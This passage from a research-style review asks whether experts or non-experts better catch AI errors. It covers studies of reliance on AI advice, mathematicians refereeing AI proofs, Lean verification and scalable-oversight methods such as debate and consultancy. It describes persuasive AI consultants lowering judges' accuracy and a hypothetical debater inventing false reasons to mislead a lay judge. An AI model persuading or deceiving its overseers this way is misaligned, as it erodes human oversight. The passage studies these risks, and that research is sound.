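One valid objection looks more like something an expert might miss. The AI reported a sales prediction model's mean squared error as about 134 million, without indicating whether that was good or bad. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". A data scientist could take the square root, get about 11,600, and compare that with typical sales, perhaps without noticing that the explanation had left this out. No data scientists took part, so this is only a guess.

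The explanation's format may also have mattered. In a second survey, with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu divided the explanations into clear steps. Eight of the nine people who saw this version of the pricing task noticed that the AI had tested only one price. When they also listed two alternatives to each step, only four of nine people noticed. But on four other tasks, people found the most flaws when they saw the alternatives. With groups this small, some of these differences could be due to chance.

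The list of true flaws combined those that the researchers and the participants found. This improves on an answer key written only by experts, because participants could add flaws that the researchers had overlooked. But Virk and Liu had no group of expert evaluators, so they could not show that an expert would have missed any of the flaws.

### When expert opinion is the answer key

When experts write the answer key and overlook an error, a non-expert who catches it is scored as raising a false alarm. The problem is worst when the experts being tested also set the key. If three pharmacists grade AI answers and their majority verdict is the key, the study can't record any errors that the pharmacists missed as a group, so it can't show that a librarian grading the same answers caught them.

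If other pharmacists wrote the key, it could include errors that the first three had missed, and the librarian would get credit for finding them. But it would still leave out errors that pharmacists in general tend to miss, which matter most here.

Researchers often use expert opinion as the standard because they want to know whether an AI model can replace expert judges. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares AI judges' ratings of emotional-support messages with the average of two clinically trained raters. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had dietitians and clinical psychologists choose the better of two AI answers. An AI judge made the same choice 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreements might have been the experts' mistakes,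 but the agreement rate can't show how many.

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) uses experts to set the grading criteria. Specialists in medicine, psychology and cosmology agreed on the criteria that matter for each task, and an AI model scores explanations by how well their claims match them. The explanation for a correct prediction of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, gets a low score if it relies on signs that clinicians rarely use. This makes sense for measuring whether an AI reasons like an expert, which is T-FIX's purpose, but it would be a poor way to discover what experts overlook.

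Non-experts can grade specialised answers more easily if they have the correct ones, because comparing two answers is much easier than finding an error without help. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers and the relevant legal documents. Their agreement was high (0.88, where 1 is perfect), and the paper reports that the task didn't require legal expertise.

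*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test in which AI models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, marked their answers. Although GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave higher marks than the human examiners did and largely overlooked the weaknesses in law and logic that they pointed out. Its marks for style and language were similar to theirs. The test included no lay markers, so it can't show whether a careful non-lawyer would have noticed the faulty logic.

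### Answer keys that don't depend on experts' judgements

Researchers can plant errors and record where they are. For example, they could change the participants' ages in an accurate summary of a drug trial from "18 to 60" to "over 65". But a set of only wrong doses and missing clinical factors would favour pharmacists. The specialists who wrote the flawed answers in *FindTheFlaws* tried to fool people with limited training, so that collection probably favours experts too. A fair comparison would also need misreported sources and internal contradictions.

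Studies can also use old AI output whose errors have since been discovered. If an AI system predicted that a patient would not develop sepsis within 12 hours, the patient's later records will show whether it was right, whatever the clinicians thought at the time. The evaluators must not know the outcome when they judge the prediction. A correct prediction can still have a bad explanation, though, and the answer key will count undiscovered errors as correct.

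Software can settle some questions immediately. A program could look up every citation in the NASA scientists' answers, or rerun the television company's analysis at each price from $800 to $1,200. It is harder to automate checking whether a real paper supports the claim that cites it, or whether an explanation leaves out something the reader needs.

These methods won't cover everything that evaluators notice. Researchers could also collect every error that either group reports and have other people investigate each one without knowing who reported it, so that a non-expert's unexpected catch could count. Some of the investigators would have to be experts, but they would be considering a specific objection, which is easier than noticing the problem unprompted. They might still reject a good objection, as some mathematicians may have done with the disputed calculus proof.

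## Experiments in which people decide with AI advice

People often use an AI system's answer to help them reach their own. A radiologist, for example, may classify a scan with the AI's suggestion on the screen, without being asked to grade the suggestion. In experiments on this kind of work, researchers compare people's final answers with an answer key, so they can measure how often experts and non-experts accept the AI's errors.

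Deciding with AI advice is slightly different from checking it. A pharmacist who knows the right dose can ignore a wrong suggestion without identifying the error or even reading the explanation.

### Overreliance and underreliance

*Overreliance* is accepting an AI system's wrong answers, and *underreliance* is rejecting its right ones. Their rates need to be read together, like detection and false alarm rates, because a person who ignores the AI completely never accepts a wrong answer from it but also rejects every right one.

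Researchers measure overreliance in two ways. Some count how often people end up with the wrong answer when the AI is wrong, which includes mistakes they would have made without advice. Others ask for the person's own answer first, then count how often someone who was right switches to the AI's wrong answer. This second method isolates the effect of the advice, but it leaves few cases to count if people are rarely right at first. Researchers who use it measure underreliance by counting how often someone who was wrong keeps their answer when the AI is right.

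### Tutors and non-tutors with the same advice

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people to judge comments in which a tutor praised a student for solving a mathematics problem. Good praise is specific and mentions effort, so "good job" doesn't qualify. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided which comments were good.

Forty-seven participants were trained tutors, and 48 were non-tutors recruited through Prolific. The tutors were not highly experienced, and their average age was 22, compared with 39 for the non-tutors. All participants took a short lesson on effective praise before starting.

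Each person judged 20 comments without help and 80 with a verdict from GPT-4, which sometimes came with highlighting, a written explanation or both. The researchers chose the comments so that the AI was right about 80% of them. Non-tutors scored higher than tutors across all 100 comments (74.7% against 71.2%), but they were wrong more often on the comments that the AI got wrong (74.4% against 66.0%).

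Those averages include the 20 comments that people judged without help. The table separates these comments from the rest, averaging the paper's figures across the four kinds of advice.

| | Tutors, no advice | Tutors, with advice | Non-tutors, no advice | Non-tutors, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all comments | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Wrong on comments the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
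| Wrong on comments the AI got right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |

Without advice, the tutors and non-tutors were about equally accurate. With it, the non-tutors agreed with the AI more often than the tutors did, whether it was right or wrong. For every 20 comments, this gave them about 1.2 more correct answers where the AI was right and 0.4 fewer where it was wrong. They scored higher overall because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong. If it had been right only half the time and people had followed it at the same rates, the tutors would have scored about 56% and the non-tutors 55%.

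Neither group was good at telling right advice from wrong. The tutors accepted right advice 12 percentage points more often than wrong advice, and the non-tutors 10 points more often. Both groups would have scored higher by always agreeing with the AI.

Because the groups started out equal, the experiment is better evidence of how willing people are to follow advice than of what experts know. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own training. That confidence kept them from following some wrong advice, but it also led them to reject correct advice they needed.

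The AI also erred mostly by rejecting good comments. Out of every 20 comments, it wrongly rejected three and wrongly approved one. A reviewer who misses an error in an AI explanation is wrongly approving something, and the paper doesn't report how often each group wrongly approved comments.

### Wrong answers and wrong explanations

An AI system can give a right answer for a wrong reason, or a wrong answer with convincing evidence. To separate these cases, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI* (explainable AI), asked 136 people to identify birds from photographs. A short test divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on it, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

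Participants named the bird species in each of 12 photographs, saw the AI's answer and an explanation, and then answered again. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six. In each set of six, three explanations fitted the AI's answer and three did not. Some participants read written explanations, which might wrongly describe the species as having a grey head. Others saw three pictures that the AI had treated as most similar to the photograph. If the AI correctly named a Nashville warbler but the pictures showed three other species, the explanation was wrong.

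When the AI's answer was wrong, experts who had started with the right answer were more likely than non-experts to keep it. But the experts kept it only 29% of the time when all three pictures showed the species that the AI had wrongly named, compared with 57% when the pictures didn't fit the AI's answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the matching pictures looked like consistent evidence. Explanations in words did not have this effect on the experts.

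When the AI's answer was right, non-experts who had started with a wrong answer were 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's if the pictures shown with it didn't match. A wrong explanation in words made them only 3 points less likely to switch. A non-expert can see that three pictures show different birds, but may not know what colour a warbler's head should be. This fits the distinction between errors that are visible in the text and errors that take domain knowledge to spot.

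It also shows a problem with measuring reliance. A non-expert who rejects the AI's answer because the pictures don't match has caught a real flaw in the explanation. If the answer happens to be right, the experiment counts the rejection as underreliance, though a review of explanations would count it as a catch.

Other people seem to explain such flaws away. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research by Morrison and others in which most participants tried to reconcile a right answer with its flawed explanation rather than doubt the answer. That resembles gap-filling, although the description includes no comparison between experts and non-experts.

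The comparison of how well the two groups resisted wrong advice is weaker than one would expect from the number of participants. Without help, the non-experts identified only 6–8% of the birds, so they had fewer than 50 right answers in total that wrong advice could overturn. Advice raised their accuracy to 43–46%, slightly below the AI's own 50%. It raised the experts' accuracy from 46–48% to 55–57%, above the AI's.

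### Journalists and crowdworkers judging news

Journalists also followed wrong advice less than crowdworkers did in an experiment on disinformation. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) had 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists rate the truthfulness of eight news items before and after seeing an AI's rating. The AI was simulated, and people had prepared its explanations.

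The AI's ratings were 75% accurate. Its advice raised the crowdworkers' accuracy from 73% to 82%, but the journalists' only from 88% to 89%. Crowdworkers who received a written explanation did nearly as well as journalists. Schmitt and colleagues describe these explanations as an idealised version of what a future fact-checking system might produce, so a real system might help less.

The AI got two ratings badly wrong, labelling a true story as fake and a fake story as true. Both groups agreed with the AI less on these stories than on others, and the journalists agreed with it much less than the crowdworkers did.

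Two stories and 27 journalists are too few for a firm conclusion. Schmitt and colleagues also chose a clearly true story and a clearly fake one, to make the AI's mistakes easier to notice. The journalists may have recognised the stories or judged them correctly from the start, without needing to notice anything suspicious about the AI's rating. The large gain for crowdworkers doesn't show that they got better at spotting the AI's errors, because most of the ratings they saw were right.

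### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether years of practice protect doctors from an AI's errors. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assign each a category on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

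| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they were right more than twice as often as the least experienced group, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience did not make radiologists much more likely to reject good suggestions.

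Everyone in this experiment was a radiologist, so it compares experts of different ability and can't show how a layperson would have done. The radiologists also saw an AI suggestion with every mammogram. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify anyway, and the radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

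In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature. Without the AI, inexperienced readers called the scans with harmless features unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the AI's false alarms, that fell to 7 of 30. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups were tiny, but the shift in the inexperienced readers' ratings was statistically significant, and the difficulty of the scans can't explain it.

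Those readers accepted warnings about problems that didn't exist. A later mammography experiment included cancers that the AI failed to flag. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the typical radiologist's detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, and that radiologists spent less time looking at the cancers. A second radiologist who hadn't seen the AI's output might find some of them, but someone without medical training probably wouldn't.

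### Experts who turn down good advice

Researchers who review earlier experiments often say that experts and novices make opposite mistakes with AI advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, summarise the pattern as experts rejecting even superior advice and novices accepting even poor advice. They attribute it mainly to how competent people feel, which may differ from how competent they are.

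In one experiment, 455 participants made personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, with advice that was always sound. In the group that received advice on every decision, people who rated their financial skills highly accepted 38.2% of it when the researchers measured acceptance at the end, while others accepted 73.4%.

Some of the refusals were reasonable, though. Each question had two equally good answers, and if a person had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other, so refusing the advice didn't make their answer worse. Wolczynski and colleagues also measured only how skilled people thought they were, so many of the "experts" may not have been experts. Because no advice was wrong, the experiment doesn't show whether the less confident group would have accepted bad advice.

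Self-rated experts accepted 53.3% of the AI's advice if it had earlier withheld advice on a couple of decisions, which was more than they accepted with constant advice. The other participants accepted 68.1%, slightly less than with constant advice. The researchers think that constantly comparing the AI's view with their own tires confident people out. If so, a company that wants experts to consider each piece of advice properly might show them less of it.

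*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports how often people accepted wrong AI advice and how often they rejected right advice. Non-experts did an art task, and professionals did a dermatology task. On questions where the AI's advice was misleading, each group was right about 51% of the time before seeing it. Afterwards, accuracy fell to 34% for the non-experts and 44% for the professionals. When the professionals were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85% of the time on average, compared with 67% for the non-experts. But when the professionals were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts.

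The tasks were different, so expertise may not explain these gaps. Within the art task, the people who did best when the AI was misleading tended to do worse when it was right. Much of their apparent skill at resisting bad advice may therefore be a general reluctance to take advice.

Not every study finds a clear difference in behaviour. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who knew less about investing said that an AI had influenced them more, a statistically significant difference. They also changed their rankings of investments more after talking to it, but that difference was not significant.

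Experts can also be very willing to take advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams, each with two AI systems as partners. The teams agreed on an answer before seeing the AIs' suggestions. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in only 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and replaced a correct answer with a wrong suggestion in 1.7%.

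These players had good reasons to listen to the AIs. In about half of the cases, they had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, and then they nearly always took an AI's suggestion. They could also see how well each system had done earlier in the tournament. But an AI's agreement can make an expert's mistake harder to correct. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the right one 64.5% of the time.

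### When overriding the AI does more harm than good

Human oversight can lower accuracy if people override an AI at the wrong times. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. All had some experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. GPT-5.1 gave them advice that was right 75% of the time.

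People rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of their decisions. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so rejecting the advice introduced an error more than twice as often as it corrected one.

Their objections were still better than random. The AI gave three times as much right advice as wrong, so random objections would have introduced three errors for each one they corrected. People rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, which correspond to the detection rate and false alarm rate used for checking explanations.

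With the same two rates, overriding would correct more errors than it introduced only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. As AI systems improve, evaluators have to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones just to avoid introducing more errors than they correct. This calculation counts all errors equally, though a missed error can matter much more than a false alarm.

The researchers also tried to help people decide when to trust the AI by showing some participants separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. These participants accepted right advice 75% of the time instead of 70%, but rejected wrong advice 36% of the time instead of 42%. The separate verdicts made people more willing to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. The increase came from cases where the two verdicts matched, although the researchers had chosen the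 cars so that the AI was equally likely to be right whether or not they matched.

Mishra and colleagues tested no experts, so their results can't show whether a car dealer would have overridden the AI more wisely.

### Whether experts ever follow more wrong advice

None of these experiments found that domain experts followed wrong advice more often overall than non-experts did, but the gap between the groups was smaller under some conditions. When Chen and colleagues gave people only a verdict and written reasons, the tutors were wrong on 75.0% of the comments that the AI got wrong and the non-tutors on 79.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The bird experts were most likely to abandon a right answer when the pictures seemed to support the AI. In both experiments, the experts were less resistant to wrong advice when it came with plausible support.

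Advice can also harm the best experts more than their colleagues. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without cancer-detection software. The original analysis had found no significant effect on average. But when the six readers who were best at telling cancers from healthy cases used the software, their detection rate for the 15 difficult cancers was 14.5 percentage points lower. The other 44 readers detected 45 easier cancers, most of which the software had detected, at a rate 1.6 points higher with the software than without it.

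One possible reason is that the best readers took the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. This could make them miss difficult cancers they would have found on their own, while other readers would have missed those cancers anyway. The analysis was exploratory, and the group of six was very small. It also compared professionals of different ability, not experts and laypeople. Even with the software, the best readers may still have found more of the difficult cancers than the others did.

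## Reported cases of who found errors in AI systems

A case can show that a kind of catch happens, but not how often. Published cases are also a poor guide to false alarms, because people are more likely to write about an outsider who found a real mistake in an AI system's work than about one whose objection was wrong. Their advantage over most experiments is that the AI systems made the errors on their own, and competent people had sometimes already accepted them.

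### A proof that OpenAI withdrew

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten research problems whose solutions they had not yet put online. They wanted to know whether AI systems could solve such problems without an expert's help (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Anyone could try the problems for about a week before the organisers released their solutions.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues thought six had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), posted six days after the attempts, lists only five. The company had first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and further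 analysis by the community.

OpenAI did not describe the flaw or name the person who found it. Paul Nelson, the mathematician who set problem 2, wrote the organisers' commentary on a different attempt at the problem, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, but it shows what someone had to know to fault a proof like this.

The problem is whether a single function, W, works for a whole family of mathematical objects. The key step is showing that a certain integral isn't zero. ChatGPT tried to choose a second function, V, so that the expression inside the integral would have the same value wherever it wasn't zero. Copies of one non-zero number can't cancel out, so this would have finished the proof. Nelson knew the strategy could not work because, in the simplest case, the integral is a Gauss sum, whose terms usually vary. He then looked for the first place where ChatGPT had claimed more about V than is generally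 true, and found it in a supposedly standard result.

Nelson therefore knew that the proof was wrong before he knew where the error was. A non-expert reading from the beginning would have reached a confidently worded sentence about a standard result and had no particular reason to question it.

OpenAI had also consulted experts before it withdrew the proof. One of its researchers, James R. Lee, said that problems 4 and 6 came from fields familiar to many on the team. He did not say this of problem 2, so the team may have lacked a specialist in that area. The proofs of problems 4 and 6 are still on the company's list. The community analysis may have included people from outside the field, but OpenAI mentions none. On the available evidence, the case supports consulting more experts in the relevant field, but not adding non-experts.

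### How specialists found the gaps

Mohammed Abouzaid, who set problem 8, also knew there had to be an error before he found it. The problem is about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. In two attempts, AI smoothed the surface near each corner and edge, then joined the results without discussing whether the choices at the corners and edges were compatible. After a careful reading, the organisers traced the error in one attempt to a claim that the regions around the edges and corners need not overlap. They must overlap, because an edge ends at a corner. A non-expert could follow that objection, but someone first had to find the claim in the technical language.

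*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) quotes Abouzaid on how strange such errors can be: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" These errors could mislead experts, because a referee who sees a specialist's vocabulary may assume that the writer has the basics right and look for mistakes elsewhere. Howlett adds that AI models cite published results as if they were stronger than they are, or bury crucial mistakes in tedious calculations. A non-expert has no such expectations about where mistakes will be, but would struggle to follow most of these proofs.

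Some errors took less knowledge to find. In a few attempts at problem 2, the AI constructed a different W for each object, although the problem requires a single W that works for all of them. This is like being asked for a master key and proving that every lock has a key. Someone trained in logic might catch this error by comparing the answer with the question, without knowing what the objects are, but in this case Nelson caught it himself.

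### A doubt about a proof that three specialists had passed

The closest case to someone outside the specialty catching an error was Google DeepMind's attempt at problem 8. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that three external specialists in symplectic geometry, the relevant field, judged the proof correct before the deadline. A mathematician inside the company, whose field the paper does not give, then expressed reservations. The team asked more people, which brought the total to seven opinions. Three of the four specialists and two of the three mathematicians from neighbouring fields considered the proof correct, and the other two called it incomplete.

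None of the seven said the argument contained an error. Most found parts of two steps vague, and they disagreed about whether a journal would publish the proof after minor revisions. This resembles the earlier disagreement over the calculus proof, in which mathematicians applied different standards to the same gap. The doubt was still useful because it led the team to look more closely at a step that three specialists had been willing to accept. But more than one person raised it, and the mathematicians from neighbouring fields were not clearly stricter than the specialists.

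### Thirty referees in the second round

The organisers graded the second round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard in June to judge 39 solutions from four AI systems. Two or three referees read each solution and gave it one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions needed, major revisions needed, or reject.

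Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to call a revision minor if a mathematician who knew the field could fix the problem so reliably that nobody would need to review the fix. This rule is sensible for a journal, but it could let a solution pass with a gap that a reader from outside the field couldn't fill.

The referees mostly agreed, with a few exceptions:

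- On one solution to problem 1, one referee asked for minor revisions because some of the wording was hard to understand. The other rated it essentially flawless, but pointed out that its summary of the strategy was misleading and perhaps simply false. The more generous referee had noticed the more serious fault, which a count of verdicts would hide.
- On one solution to problem 8, the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions.
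- On one solution to problem 10, all three asked for major revisions, but one of them was close to rejecting it.

Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten because some answers fell very close to the threshold.

The referees were also good at finding citation errors, which a non-expert could often find in principle. One solution to problem 4 relied on a theorem that was essentially the result it was meant to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. In the disputed solution to problem 8, the AI cited two sources for a claim, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but checked the sources anyway, which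 the pharmacist in the dosing example might not have done.

The instructions may explain the difference. The organisers had asked the referees to comment on citations, and the referees reported missing or wrong ones in more than half of the solutions. Only one of the NASA scientists deliberately checked citations before receiving a checklist.

Other citation errors would be hard for a non-expert to catch. In one solution to problem 5, the AI cited a result as true "everywhere" when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical term that allows for negligible exceptions. A careful reader who checked the source might notice the missing "almost", but would have to know the field to see that the whole proof depended on it. Abouzaid and colleagues say the error would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate. The second round had no non-expert referees, so it can't show how many of these errors non-experts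 would have caught, or whether they would have found any that the referees missed.

### What people still check when a computer checks the proof

By November 2026, major AI proofs often came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic.

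On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean version has 17 million lines. A referee reading nonstop at ten seconds a line would need more than five years to finish it.

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had to establish:

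1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is that statement, and not a different one.
4. The proof is valid.

Computers could do nearly all the work on the last three. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), for example, reports that independently written checking programs accepted the proof. The first needed people, and experts in Lean and in number theory had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly.

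Most new theorems don't already have a vetted statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that AI-generated code needs certain tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody had yet done them systematically. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the post estimates that for around 38 of 290 theorems, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did. Similarly, a program could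 confirm the arithmetic in the dosing example despite the missing factor.

The best person to check a formal statement depends on what might be wrong with it. Someone who reads Lean well but doesn't know commutative algebra could probably see that the code states the corollary and not the main theorem. A logician could notice that the code only requires some y for every x, when it should require a single y that works for every x. Only a specialist is likely to notice that a definition in the code differs subtly from the one mathematicians in the field use.

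Specialists might also be at a disadvantage because they know what the theorem ought to be and may read a missing condition into the code, while someone new to the field has to take the code literally. This is only a guess based on research on gap-filling. Researchers could test it by removing a condition from some formal statements and giving the statements to number theorists and to Lean programmers. Until then, the Mathlib approach of using experts in both Lean and the field seems safer.

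### Problems that ordinary users noticed first

None of these mathematical cases involves an outsider catching an error that specialists had missed. A clearer example comes from Twitter, which used an AI system to crop pictures for previews. Twitter had tested the system for racial and gender bias before release and found none. In 2020, users noticed that when a picture showed a white person and a Black person, the preview often kept the white person. They tested many pairs of faces and posted the results.

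*Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), by Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then confirmed that the system favoured white people over Black people, although the difference from equal treatment was only about four percentage points on average. The striking examples users had shared could not have established the size of the bias.

Users had also complained that the system cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their faces, but the researchers did not confirm this. For both men and women, only about three crops in a hundred were centred somewhere other than the head, and those tended to focus on details such as the number on a sports shirt. Users had therefore been right about one problem and wrong about another, and it took specialists with a proper sample to establish this.

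*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) argues that users can find problems like these during ordinary use, whether or not they understand the algorithm, and that formal audits can miss them. The Twitter users' main advantage was probably their number and the variety of their pictures, and their ignorance of machine learning may have been irrelevant.

In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a tool to help users look for errors more systematically. The user rates a small number of online comments, and the tool predicts how that person would rate thousands of others and shows where the predictions differ from an AI system's ratings. Seventeen people without technical training used it to audit a system that detects abusive comments. They found some problems already known from formal audits and others that had received little attention. For example,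 the system missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed.

Unlike the evidence about Twitter, these findings rest on comparisons between the system's ratings and participants' own opinions, some of which the tool predicted. People can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is abusive. A participant's disagreement with the system shows that it doesn't work well for that person, but someone still has to find out how many others feel the same way.

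### Experts on their own situation

Calling these users non-experts is also slightly misleading. Someone who hears a reclaimed slur among friends every week has long experience with how that word is used, and the engineer who built the system is the non-expert on that question. People who speak a minority language or know the rules of their own workplace have similar expertise in those subjects.

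Such knowledge can matter in mathematics too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI researchers claimed or suggested that GPT-5 had solved open problems from a website about Paul Erdős's problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the site, objected that this was misleading because the AI had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Bloom is an expert in the subject, but he also knew that "open" on his website meant he wasn't aware of a solution.

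A patient may have the same kind of advantage over a pharmacist. Suppose the woman in the dosing example has recently lost weight and now weighs 52 kg, not 60. Her creatinine clearance is then about 42 mL per minute even without the missing factor, which is below the cut-off of 45. Nothing in the explanation or its sources would reveal this error, and training in pharmacology would not help anyone find it. The patient could correct the weight at once, but would need the pharmacist to tell her that it changes the dose.

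## Tests of scalable oversight with judges who know less than the AI

Researchers who test scalable oversight methods mostly recruit non-experts as judges. A layperson judging a model that knows more medicine than they do is in much the same position as a future specialist judging a model that knows more medicine than anyone. Because most of the judges are non-experts, the experiments provide a good deal of evidence about which errors non-experts miss and what might help them, but little about which errors experts miss.

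### Debate, consultancy and sandwiching

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems try to persuade the same judge:

1. The researchers take a question with two possible answers and have one AI system argue for each.
2. The systems present their arguments, read each other's and respond, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
3. The judge (a person or a weaker AI model) reads the exchange and chooses an answer.
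4. If developers are using the debate for training, they reward the system that the judge sided with.

Debate relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute. The judge doesn't need to know the answer, but has to recognise the better argument, and true arguments have to be more persuasive on the whole than false ones. Human biases could prevent this. Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, credit Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) with raising the problem. Building better AI debaters would not settle whether human biases prevent debate from working, so researchers have to show arguments to human judges and see which ones they believe.

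In *consultancy*, a single AI system argues for one answer, and the judge may ask it questions before deciding. There is no opposing AI, so the judge has to find any weaknesses in the argument without help. Researchers usually assign the consultant the right answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it chooses, which is closer to how people use AI. A judge who always agrees is then as accurate as the model, and that score is much harder to beat.

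Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching* in 2021 as a way to test scalable oversight methods. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than unaided non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts then do the task with the model's help, using debate or another method, and experts check the results. If the non-experts do nearly as well as experts, the method may also help when nobody is expert enough to check.

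Sandwiching uses the experts' verdicts as the answer key, so it can show non-experts catching up with experts but not finding anything the experts missed.

### Missing a text or missing expertise

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported the best-known early successes for debate. Both studies used questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. In both studies, judges were right more often with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

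These judges could not see the text, but most could have answered the questions after reading it. A debater could give them what they needed by quoting the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

A judge who lacks expertise may be able to settle some disputes between AI systems but not others. Suppose two systems debate the dosing explanation in front of a librarian. One says the trial had no patients over 65 and quotes the abstract, which says "aged 18 to 60". The librarian can settle this at once. Then the same system says the formula needs a factor of 0.85 for women, and its opponent falsely replies that doctors no longer use the factor for patients over 65. The librarian doesn't know which system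 to believe. Looking up the formula might help, but the opponent can invent a reason why the source doesn't apply.

Success with hidden stories is therefore stronger evidence about catching errors visible in the text than about catching errors that require domain knowledge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, with weak AI models as judges. The judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering directly, unless the debaters had information the judges lacked.

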